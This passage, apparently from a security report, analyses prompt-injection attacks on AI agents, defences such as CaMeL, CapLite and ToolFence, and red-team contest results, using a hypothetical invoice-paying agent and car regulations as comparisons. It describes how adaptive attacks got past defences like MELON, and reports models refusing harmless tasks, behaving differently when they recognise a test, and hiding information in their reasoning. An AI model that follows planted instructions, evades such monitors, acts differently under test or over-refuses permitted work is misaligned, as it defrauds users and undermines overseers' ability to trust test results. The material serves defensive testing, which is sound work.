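Two newer designs are meant to reduce these drawbacks. CapLite, from Xu and colleagues, fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any outside data. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 cases, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. It completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agent. As it stands, CapLite would suit the invoice agent poorly. Nobody states the payee and amount of each invoice in advance,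 so it would ask an employee to confirm almost every payment.

ToolFence (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) turns the user's request into permissions that specify where each value must come from. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, but completion of harmless tasks fell by 2.0 percentage points. Its runtime overhead was 1.63×, compared with 12.95× for CaMeL.

In ToolFence's main example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, and ToolFence blocks any account number that comes from elsewhere. But the invoice agent's attacker writes the bill, so this permission would approve the theft. The permission would have to name the supplier's record instead. ToolFence also lets a separate model grant permissions that the original plan left out. This makes it more flexible, but Ma and colleagues found that DRIFT, a design that also uses a model to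 judge exceptions, let through 6.4% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini after they rewrote the attacks, up from 2.6%.

The invoice agent has an advantage over the general-purpose assistants in these tests because it does much the same job every day. Its builder can write the program and policies once, have people review them, and use the learned model only to extract the fields. This avoids programs that fail to run and policies that a model writes too loosely. The agent could not improvise when an invoice is unusual, and would have to pass it to a person.

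### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to limit the damage. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session, a stretch of work in which the model keeps the same text in its input. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. The reasoning is that a damaging attack usually needs a way in, something worth taking or controlling, and a way out.

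The invoice agent has all three. Accepting email only from known suppliers would reduce the first, though an attacker might control a known supplier's mailbox. Without access to the accounts, the agent could not match invoices to orders. The remaining option is to let the agent prepare payments and have an employee approve them.

Suppose 500 of the 2,000 monthly messages are invoices and a proper check of each takes six minutes. Approving every payment would take an employee 50 hours a month, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. The employee might also stop looking closely. Li and colleagues note in their ToolFence paper that users accept the vast majority of permission requests, and Meta lists blind confirmation as one way a design that follows its rule can fail.

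Meta's article reports no attack tests and doesn't measure how much less useful the rule makes agents, so the argument for the rule rests on its logic. The rule works best as a quick check of a proposed design. It can't show that a permitted combination is safe, because an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads outside email and sees private accounts could give an employee false advice.

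### The comparison with a car's gateway

Car designers face a related problem because the entertainment system needs an outside connection and the brakes do not. They often put the two on separate networks joined by a gateway, a control unit that passes only certain messages between them. R155 lists circumventing this separation as a threat, with unprotected gateways as an example. Its mitigation (M23) is only to follow best practice in development, design and integration, so it doesn't prescribe a gateway.

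CaMeL's interpreter resembles a gateway because it is a fixed program between the part that outsiders can influence and the part that can do damage. The Rule of Two is more like leaving out one of the connections. An entertainment system with no connection to the brakes can't send them a message, even if an attacker fully controls it.

The comparison is weaker for the information that has to pass through. The brakes need almost nothing from the entertainment system, so a gateway can have a short list of permitted messages and ignore the rest. But the invoice agent can't pay anybody without some outside information. A gateway that checked only a message's format would accept the attacker's account number, because it looks like any other, so the interpreter also has to check where the number came from.

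*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about sandboxes, which restrict the systems a program can reach. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, a hijacked agent can still email confidential data to an attacker. CaMeL can also check the origin of the data in each message.

Both kinds of barrier can fail if an attacker can alter them. In the Jeep attack, the radio's second chip passed little beyond a fixed list of messages until the attackers replaced the chip's software. The invoice agent's payment rules would be just as vulnerable if the agent could edit them, so they belong in a system that the agent cannot write to.

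### Comparing the measured results

The figures below come from different models, tasks and attacks, so they show the kind of trade-off each defence involves but can't be used to rank the defences. Every attack rate also depends on how hard the testers tried.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Lost usefulness | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained instruction ranking | Opus 5: 0% in 129 browser scenarios; 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test | Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one benchmark | No extra model calls |
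| Classifier (PIGuard) | 0% of standard attacks; 28.0% of rewritten ones | A quarter to a half of harmless tasks; more where tasks include helpful instructions | One extra model, usually small |
| CaMeL | 0.2% on average across five models in a system of several agents | 13.4 points with two strong models; every task in AgentDyn | About 2.8 times the tokens; 12.95× runtime overhead |
| CapLite | 0 of 13,935 | 21 points under attack, with mostly small models | About 40% fewer tokens than no defence |
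| ToolFence | 0%, down from 21.2%, with Qwen3-max | 2.0 points | 1.63× runtime overhead |
| Rule of Two | Not measured | Depends on which property the agent gives up | Employees' time, if they approve actions |

### A set of protections for the invoice agent

Most importantly, neither the email nor the model should determine where money goes. The builder should write the matching program, following the CaMeL example, and use the model to extract an order number, an amount and an account number in fixed formats. The program pays only the account on the supplier's record and only the amount on the order. The builder removes the agent's permission to change orders, bank details or the program, and the program doesn't use the agent's notes when making payments.

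An employee handles every invoice that doesn't match. For a change of bank details, the employee phones the supplier on the number already on file, and the software requires a second person to confirm the change. If 50 of the 500 invoices need attention at six minutes each, the employee spends five hours a month on them, instead of the 50 hours it would take to check all 500. The second person's time is extra. The payment system independently enforces the limits on unknown accounts, order totals and newly added accounts.

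Web searches should run in a separate session with no access to company data, since a web address can carry confidential information out, as it did in EchoLeak. The results can go to the employee who deals with unusual invoices, but not to the payment program.

The company should still choose a model that resists planted instructions well, because a model that follows them produces wrong fields and wastes employees' time. The company should add a classifier only to warn the employee about suspicious messages. If the classifier could discard mail, the company would lose genuine invoices, and the payment rules don't depend on the classifier.

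In R155's terms, the builder would keep M10 as a check on senders, document why it is not enough, and name the matching program and payment limits as the additional mitigation. Auditors are familiar with email authentication, M7, M18 and M21, and the program is short enough for them to read.

### The remaining risk

An attacker can now receive money only by getting a false account onto a supplier's record. This moves the risk from the model to the employees who approve changes. Suppose all 20 monthly attacks become requests to change bank details, or 240 requests a year. If employees wrongly approve 0.1% of them, the company makes such a mistake about once every four years. If they approve 1%, it makes 2.4 mistakes a year, the same as the number of false payments expected from the original agent. The new design is therefore safer only if employees actually make the phone calls.

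The limit on new accounts caps the loss from each mistake at €5,000 in the first 30 days, even if the attacker sends thirty invoices. After that, the loss could grow until the real supplier complains that nobody has paid it.

Other risks remain. A dishonest supplier could bill for an open order without delivering the goods, since the program compares the invoice only with the order. An attacker could also send hundreds of invoices that don't match, to delay genuine payments or wear down the people checking them. A mistake in the builder's program would affect all 1,000 companies that use the agent, as would a shared weakness in the model. But an email that fools the model in all 1,000 copies no longer produces 1,000 payments to the attacker, because the payment rules don't depend on the model's judgment.

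## Testing resistance to hijacking before release

R155 requires a car maker to test whether its protections work before a vehicle type can be approved. The testing must be "appropriate and sufficient", and the application must describe the tests and their outcome. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done enough testing, but R155 doesn't define "sufficient".

The authority runs sample tests only to check that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented, and it tests mainly against risks the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer underrates a risk, outsiders are therefore less likely to test the protection against it.

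Checking that an agent's defenses have been implemented would show very little. An authority could confirm that the invoice agent's filter was switched on without learning how often attacks get past it.

### Why one car can stand for thousands

A tester can send a brake control unit an update with an invalid signature and see whether the unit installs it. One test is enough to answer this for every unit with the same hardware and software, because they will all respond the same way each time. Some attacks on cars are less predictable, such as an electromagnetic pulse that works only if the timing is right, so testers have to repeat them.

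Copies of the invoice agent's model are also identical, so a tester needs only one. But the model follows no written rule for invoices, so refusing one false invoice is weak evidence that it will refuse the next. The same email can even succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Testers therefore have to try a sample of attacks and report how often they succeed, instead of a pass or a fail.

### New attacks on a familiar benchmark

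In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an experiment on how much that rate depends on the choice of attacks. It tested agents on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. In each test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads contains instructions for a malicious one. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

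The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks. They tested these attacks on office tasks they had set aside, so they could not have tailored the wording to those tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings.

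An authority that relied on the existing attacks would have approved the agent based on a figure about seven times too low. The model is now too old for the 81% to be a good guide to current agents, but an authority could make the same mistake with any model.

CAISI also made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft seldom succeeded but would have done great damage, while running a malicious script was dangerous and often succeeded. An average over such different tasks is of little use to a company, so a test of the invoice agent should give separate rates for false payments, altered bank details and leaked data.

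### A contest with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analyses a three-week public contest hosted by the security firm Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers concealed. Each scenario showed an agent partway through a task and gave the participant one place to insert text. In one, participants had to write a fake marketing email that made an assistant mark an urgent contract deadline as read. An attack counted as a success only if it also left no trace in the agent's final answer to the user.

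Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Resistance had little to do with general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that users could use such comparisons when choosing a model.

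The contest made hijacking easier in some ways than it would be in practice. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked developers to turn off their filters. But the secrecy requirement lowered the reported success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline figure, and in roughly half of those cases its answer showed some sign of the hijacking. For the invoice agent, the higher figure is the relevant one, because the company loses the money even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

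The researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. Testers who want demanding attacks should therefore develop them on the most resistant model available. One template, which described the model as being inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This supports the earlier concern that a single attack could work on many copies of an agent, including copies built on different models.

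The contest's 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is an average over all attempts, including beginners'. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports much higher rates for the same model on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

| What the testers measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the contest | 0.5% |
| Successful replays of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
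| Success of one very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Success within 10 very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios in which at least one participant succeeded | 35.1% |
| Success within 100 very strong attacks | 63% |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these figures. A rule that required a hijacking rate "below 1%" but didn't specify the test would let this model pass or fail depending on which test the developer chose.

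### Attackers who study the defence

The contest tested models without their filters. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users seeking harmful answers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

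The automated attacks were written in a loop by a program that proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence, but the adapted ones succeeded over 95% of the time. A typical successful attack presented the malicious action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request doesn't show that this claim is false.

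Knowledge of the defence helped the attackers further. MELON runs the agent a second time with only a request to summarise what it has read, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. The program's attacks succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about MELON. When it had details of how MELON works, it added a line telling the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

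The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of scenarios, the participants together found a successful attack in every one, while the automated search found one in 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the humans because there were so many of them, but testing with automated attacks alone would have missed weaknesses in nearly a third of these scenarios.

These results are close to a worst case. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, so they did not limit the attackers' computing power, and in some tests the attacking program received a filter's suspicion rating for each attempt. A criminal who sends false invoices would usually learn only whether the money arrived. The study is strong evidence against relying on a model or a filter to recognise attacks. However, none of the 12 defences it tested worked like CaMeL or the invoice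 agent's payment program, which limit what a hijacked model can do by enforcing fixed rules outside the model.

### Measured rates in late 2026

Developers now publish hijacking rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives results from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from contests held earlier in the year. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts in the July Gray Swan test reported earlier, but the two tests may not have used the same attacks.

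In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts, well below the 8.5% in the external test. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap may have several causes. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model and to generate the internal tests, and a model is likely to do better against the kind of attacks it has trained on.

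The external figure could also understate a determined attacker's success rate, because participants devised those attacks against earlier models. Even so, the improvement over Sol is large. The best current models resist most known attacks, but an attacker with 15 attempts still succeeds in roughly 2% to 9% of the scenarios in these published tests.

### What 600 clean trials show

Suppose a tester sends the invoice agent 600 hostile emails and none succeeds. If each email has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^600. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.5%, and smaller for any higher p. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 0.5%. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

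If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives this chance with p set to the upper limit on the success rate after 600 and after 6,000 trials with no successful attacks.

| Attacks that the agent receives | At 0.5% (600 clean trials) | At 0.05% (6,000 clean trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 240 (one year at 20 a month) | 70% | 11% |
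| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but the test cannot rule out any rate below it. At 0.5%, the original invoice agent would make about 1.2 false payments a year. The tester would need about 7,200 trials without a successful hijacking to show, with the same confidence, that the agent would make no more than one false payment in ten years.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true hijacking rate of 0.1% would fail the 600-email test 45% of the time. A better rule would allow up to four successful hijackings in 2,000 trials. Passing would still show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, but the agent with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 95% of the time.

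The tester must set the number of trials in advance and report every run. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 5% chance of getting through 600 trials without a failure. But if its builder could repeat the test 20 times and submit only the best result, the chance of getting at least one run with no failures would be 64%.

Rewording the same attack many times does not produce independent trials either. Suppose the 600 emails consist of 30 ideas, each in 20 versions, and the versions of each idea all succeed or all fail. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.5% to 9.5%.

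### Why practice makes the figures optimistic

The calculation assumes that the attacker's emails resemble those in the test, but an attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent can choose to send only emails that have worked there. At a success rate of 0.5%, finding such an email would take 200 attempts on average. In the contest's replays, attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. If the victim's copy behaved like the attacker's, that email would have about a 50% chance of producing a false payment on the first attempt, a hundred times the rate in the test.

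The attacker could allow for differences in the victim's records by practising with several invented sets and choosing an email that worked with all of them.

Repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 also succeeded less often than the formula predicts. If a single very strong attack succeeds 4.7% of the time, independent attempts would succeed 38% of the time within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard, so many of the extra attempts went into scenarios where attacks almost never succeeded. This should reassure a company only if it knows that its own agent is one of the hard cases, and an attacker who can choose among victims will look for the easy ones.

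### What a test protocol should fix

R155 leaves manufacturers and authorities to decide the details of "sufficient" testing. For an agent, the rules should settle at least some of those details before testing starts. Testers should attack the complete agent, with its filters on and simulated money in the accounts.

The contest's prizes came to about 15 US cents per attempt, or roughly $30 for each success against Opus 4.5. This understates the cost of the attacks because many participants presumably also took part for interest or reputation. But a criminal who could collect €5,000 from one false invoice, or €150,000 from thirty, can afford to spend much more. The protocol should give testers at least as much money, computing power and time as an attacker could reasonably devote to stealing such sums.

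Testers should report the attack success rate for each harmful action after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so that the company can use the figure that matches its situation. An attacker can send the invoice agent 100 emails for almost nothing, so the rate for one attempt would be of little use in that case.

Testers need full details of the defences, a private copy of the agent for practice, and time to adapt their attacks after seeing the results. They should include skilled people as well as automated attackers. A fixed set of old attacks is still worth running first because it takes little effort, and an agent that fails it needs no further testing. Passing it shows only that the agent resists those attacks.

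An agent's testers should be independent of its builder. Nasr and colleagues overturned near-zero attack success rates that the defences' own designers had reported. Outsiders might have found weaknesses simply because they had more resources, but designers also have less incentive to keep looking. R155 lets an authority test "in collaboration with" the manufacturer, which makes sense when the manufacturer has to supply equipment and explain how it works, but an agent's builder should not choose the attacks or decide when to stop. The testers should earn more for finding a weakness than for finding none, and they need attacks that the model developer has not used in training.

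Under R155, a manufacturer must confirm at least once a year that its protections still work. That is too infrequent for agents, because attackers can find new methods even if the product stays the same. Gray Swan held its contest in the last quarter of 2025 and five more times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models had almost perfect scores on them. A reasonable rule would be for a test result to expire after three months, or sooner if someone publishes an attack that works on the agent.

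Each new model version also needs its own test results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, five months after the release of Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 came out in between. A builder that always used the newest model might need new tests before the three months were up.

### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. Engineers had written this behaviour into the code, where investigators could find it. A learned model might come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and investigators could not find this by reading its code.

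Claude Fable 5 refused more than half the harmless tasks in one benchmark, as described earlier, and may have done so because it associated the benchmark with attacks. A model that is unusually cautious during a test will appear harder to hijack and less useful than it is in normal use. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested is one limit on its evidence about Astra's behaviour in general, and warns that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

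Testers could look for clues in the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it.

More realistic tests should help, though they will not always produce higher hijacking rates. In the contest, the coding scenarios came closest to real work because the organisers based them on genuine transcripts. Attacks succeeded least often in these scenarios, at a rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.8% in scenarios where agents used other tools. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen similar material in their safety training.

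The company could check for this effect by giving the invoice agent the same genuine invoices in the test and in a supervised pilot. If the agent rejects 30% of them in the test but only 2% in the pilot, the test probably understates its hijacking rate at work. During the pilot, the company could also hide test attacks among the real mail, each asking for a one-cent payment to an account the company controls. If none of 240 such emails succeeded, the upper limit on the hijacking rate would be about 1.2%. That limit is too high for these emails to replace the main test, but they would be enough to reveal a large difference between the agent's behaviour in testing and at work.

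The payment program recommended earlier avoids the problem because it is ordinary software that cannot distinguish a test from real work. The tester can bypass the model and enter false fields directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The order number, amount and account can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, and the program should pay only when all three are right. Every copy of the program will give the same answers, so an authority can use the kind of sample test that R155 prescribes for cars on this part of the agent. No such program checks the agent's web searches or the information it gives employees, so the authority would still have to rely on measured rates for these.

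## Arguing for safety when tests cannot cover everything

A hijacking rate is measured on only a sample of the emails an agent might receive. Vehicle regulators face the same problem with automated driving, where learned models interpret the road and sometimes choose the manoeuvre. No test programme can include every junction, storm and pedestrian. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), which WP.29 adopted on 24 June 2026, therefore requires manufacturers to argue from evidence that an automated driving system is safe enough.

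### What R185 requires

R185 applies to vehicles that can do all the driving under stated conditions, for example on motorways. WP.29 adopted it together with GTR 26, a global technical regulation with the same technical foundation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a global technical regulation is a template, which countries such as the United States, China and Canada may or may not turn into law, and is not binding in the way a UN regulation is.

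R185 is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, R185 will take effect around 30 January 2027.

*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, show that its test environments are credible, and present a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on them, and each vehicle must record safety-related data.

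The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, because each has gaps. A simulation can run a rare situation thousands of times but may get the grip of a wet road wrong. A track shows how the real car behaves, but only in the few situations testers set up. Public roads produce unexpected situations, but rarely dangerous ones. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a late proposal from the UN commission that hosts WP.29, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The simulated mailboxes used to test agents need a similar statement, since a model may recognise them as a test.

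According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft global regulation set no numerical performance limits. For example, one of its rules is that the system's driving must not cause a collision.

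### How safe is safe enough

The general standard requires the system to pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, supported adoption of the global regulation but objected that nobody can yet measure this benchmark. It also complained that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough, which leaves them with an infinite number of possible tests.

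The Alliance's complaint about the benchmark seems right, even though the Alliance has an interest in lighter duties and US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective in a way that European law does not. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply the comparison with a human driver, provided they explain their choice, with no approach presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with very different amounts of evidence.

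The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a competent and careful clerk. The comparison is useful because clerks also pay false invoices, so it would be unfair to demand that an agent never does. But comparing average error rates leaves out the risk of many agents failing at once. A thousand copies of an agent might fall for the same email in the same week, which is unlikely to happen with clerks at a thousand companies.

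### Security, updates and AI in the new rules

Inside Global Tech reports that automated driving systems must include cybersecurity and software update capabilities. The detailed duties seem to remain in R155 and R156. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security vendor AUTOCRYPT, says the new framework treats cybersecurity as a duty over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with those two regulations. Under draft guidance on reporting, R155 also takes precedence wherever a country applies it.

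A safety case for a car depends on security work done under another regulation. Evidence that a car brakes for pedestrians holds only while nobody has altered the software that controls the brakes. A reviewer has to know which of the safety case's claims would fail if an attacker got into the car's software.

R185 leaves the choice of technology open, so a manufacturer may use a learned model for some or all of the driving. The draft global regulation contained a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and in December 2025 the suppliers' and car makers' associations submitted a clarification of it, CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025). The hardest case, an "end-to-end" system in which a single model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do, is still unresolved. In October 2026 Japan proposed a way to deal with such systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of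 the proposal, the concerns are that outsiders can see little of how the model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan wants to discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, which suggests that R185 has none for them.

The original invoice agent is end-to-end in the same sense, because one model reads the invoice, checks it and decides to pay. All three of Japan's concerns apply to it.

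### The debate behind the rules

WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, had discussed learned models for several years before this. The record of its September 2022 session accompanies FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from an international federation of motoring organisations. France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed that people must be able to check that AI systems work properly. FIA preferred models with a narrow task, trained on examples with known answers, and described this as a conservative position. OICA's expert agreed with FIA about models that keep learning after sale. If the software matters for an approval, a new version needs approval too.

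When OICA presented CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), its representative argued that the existing regulations still worked for machine learning as manufacturers were using it, and that new rules were not needed. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, praised the paper for describing good practice, in which a developer tests the software, freezes it and then deploys it.

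Freezing a model identifies which version the evidence applies to, but doesn't establish how much evidence is enough, because even a frozen model can respond differently when its input is reworded. Statistical testing only partly meets France's demand for a way to check the system, which is harder to meet than the demand for a fixed version.

In October 2026, the Netherlands instead proposed an "AI Management System" that would regulate AI through a manufacturer's processes, including those for handling data, developing and verifying models, and controlling changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures. Hijacking would still require such tests, because only testing each model shows how often it follows planted instructions.

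R185 leaves some of these questions for later. The United Kingdom has listed requirements in it that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. A new working group will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Its list of work includes end-to-end AI.

### A safety case for the invoice agent

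A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the use of safety cases for autonomous vehicles to UL 4600, a safety standard published in 2020. Safety cases are used because older standards deal with faults and functional shortcomings, while learned models behave probabilistically (*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, 2026).

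The safety case should also list its defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides generic templates for defeaters and a template for a system in which a safety monitor watches over a learned component. The payment program recommended earlier has a similar role to that monitor, since it checks what the invoice agent's model has extracted before any money moves.

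In the redesigned invoice agent, that program pays only accounts on suppliers' records, and employees confirm changes of bank details by phone. The top claim might be that attackers who send messages to the agent will cost the company, on average, no more than €10,000 a year in false payments. Four sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The program pays only accounts on suppliers' records | Tests of all eight combinations of right and wrong fields; a review of the code and the agent's permissions | Another route to the bank, such as a login left over from the original agent |
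| Attackers send at most 240 false requests to change bank details a year | A year of mail records | Attackers send more, or the records omit requests that nobody recognised as false |
| Employees approve at most 0.5% of false requests | 600 test requests, none approved | Employees recognised the tests, or real attackers are more convincing |
| A second check within 30 days finds at least 95% of the false accounts that employees approved | 60 planted false accounts, all found | Both checks rely on a phone number that the attacker controls |

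Employees would approve 240 × 0.5% = 1.2 false accounts a year. The payment system sends at most €5,000 to a new account in its first 30 days, so these would cost up to €6,000. The second check would miss 5% of them, or 0.06 a year. If each missed account costs another €50,000 before the real supplier complains, that adds €3,000, for a total of at most €9,000, just within the claimed limit.

Each of the two test results gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 10%, so the combined figure has only 90% confidence, even if nothing in the last column happens.

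Most companies could not run 600 convincing tests on their own finance team. The builder could run six at each of 100 customers, but the result would be an average, which could hide careless staff at any one company, so each deployer would still need some evidence of its own. Unlike a car maker, the builder can't write the whole case, because only the first sub-claim is about its product.

The case is also limited to false payments. The company would need separate claims about leaked data and misleading advice to employees, which the payment program does not check.

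Even so, the argument is more useful than a test certificate because a reader who doubts the total can see which number to question. If employees approve 1% of requests instead of 0.5%, the expected loss doubles to €18,000 and the top claim fails.

### Who checks the argument

The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it and wants it to succeed. The draft global regulation called for an independent review, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation noted that the draft left open whether the reviewer may be an employee, what qualifications they need, and who is responsible if an approved system proves unsafe. The Alliance also asserted that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft.

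An agent's safety case would probably be shorter than a car's, but its reviewer would need to understand both payment controls and attacks on learned models. The reviewer should mainly look for defeaters that the builder has missed. In this example, an hour spent looking for a forgotten bank login may be more useful than sending another hundred test emails. An outsider is more likely to look, because the builder's staff believe they removed the login.

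### Hazards that adapt

A car's safety case can draw on past driving because most road hazards, such as a deer running into the road, are not planned by someone who has studied the car's software or practised on a copy of it. R185's annex on scenarios describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). If a fleet drives 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash, its operator can say with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, and can expect this to hold next year on similar roads.

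Suppose the original invoice agent receives 1,200 hostile emails over five years and makes no false payments. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.25% per email, or 0.6 false payments a year at 240 attacks. This limit assumes that next year's attackers will send the same kinds of email. If one of them finds a wording that works half the time and the rest copy it, 240 attacks would produce about 120 false payments, and the five-year record would have been almost no help in predicting them.

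Near misses are also less informative about attacks than about crashes. The European Commission tested warning signs on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Such signs work because the same conditions, such as driving too close, lead to both near misses and crashes. A company that blocks 50 clumsy attacks sent as invoices may learn little about a careful attacker, who can practise elsewhere and may leave no near misses.

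This contrast has exceptions. Other drivers may learn that an automated car always gives way and start to cut in front of it, and a stranger can put a sticker on a road sign. Some criminals don't adapt, and send the same email to everyone for years. But unlike a snowstorm, a person who finds a weakness in a payment agent has a reason to exploit it again, because doing so can be profitable.

A car can also often detect when it has left the conditions it was approved for, such as in heavy snow, and hand over control or stop. An AI agent may have no sign that the conditions behind its safety case have changed, because an effective false invoice looks like ordinary mail.

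### What a security argument can rest on

The four sub-claims above depend on attackers to different degrees. The weakest is that attackers send at most 240 requests a year. If they sent ten times as many, employees would approve 12 false accounts, and the expected loss would rise from €9,000 to €90,000.

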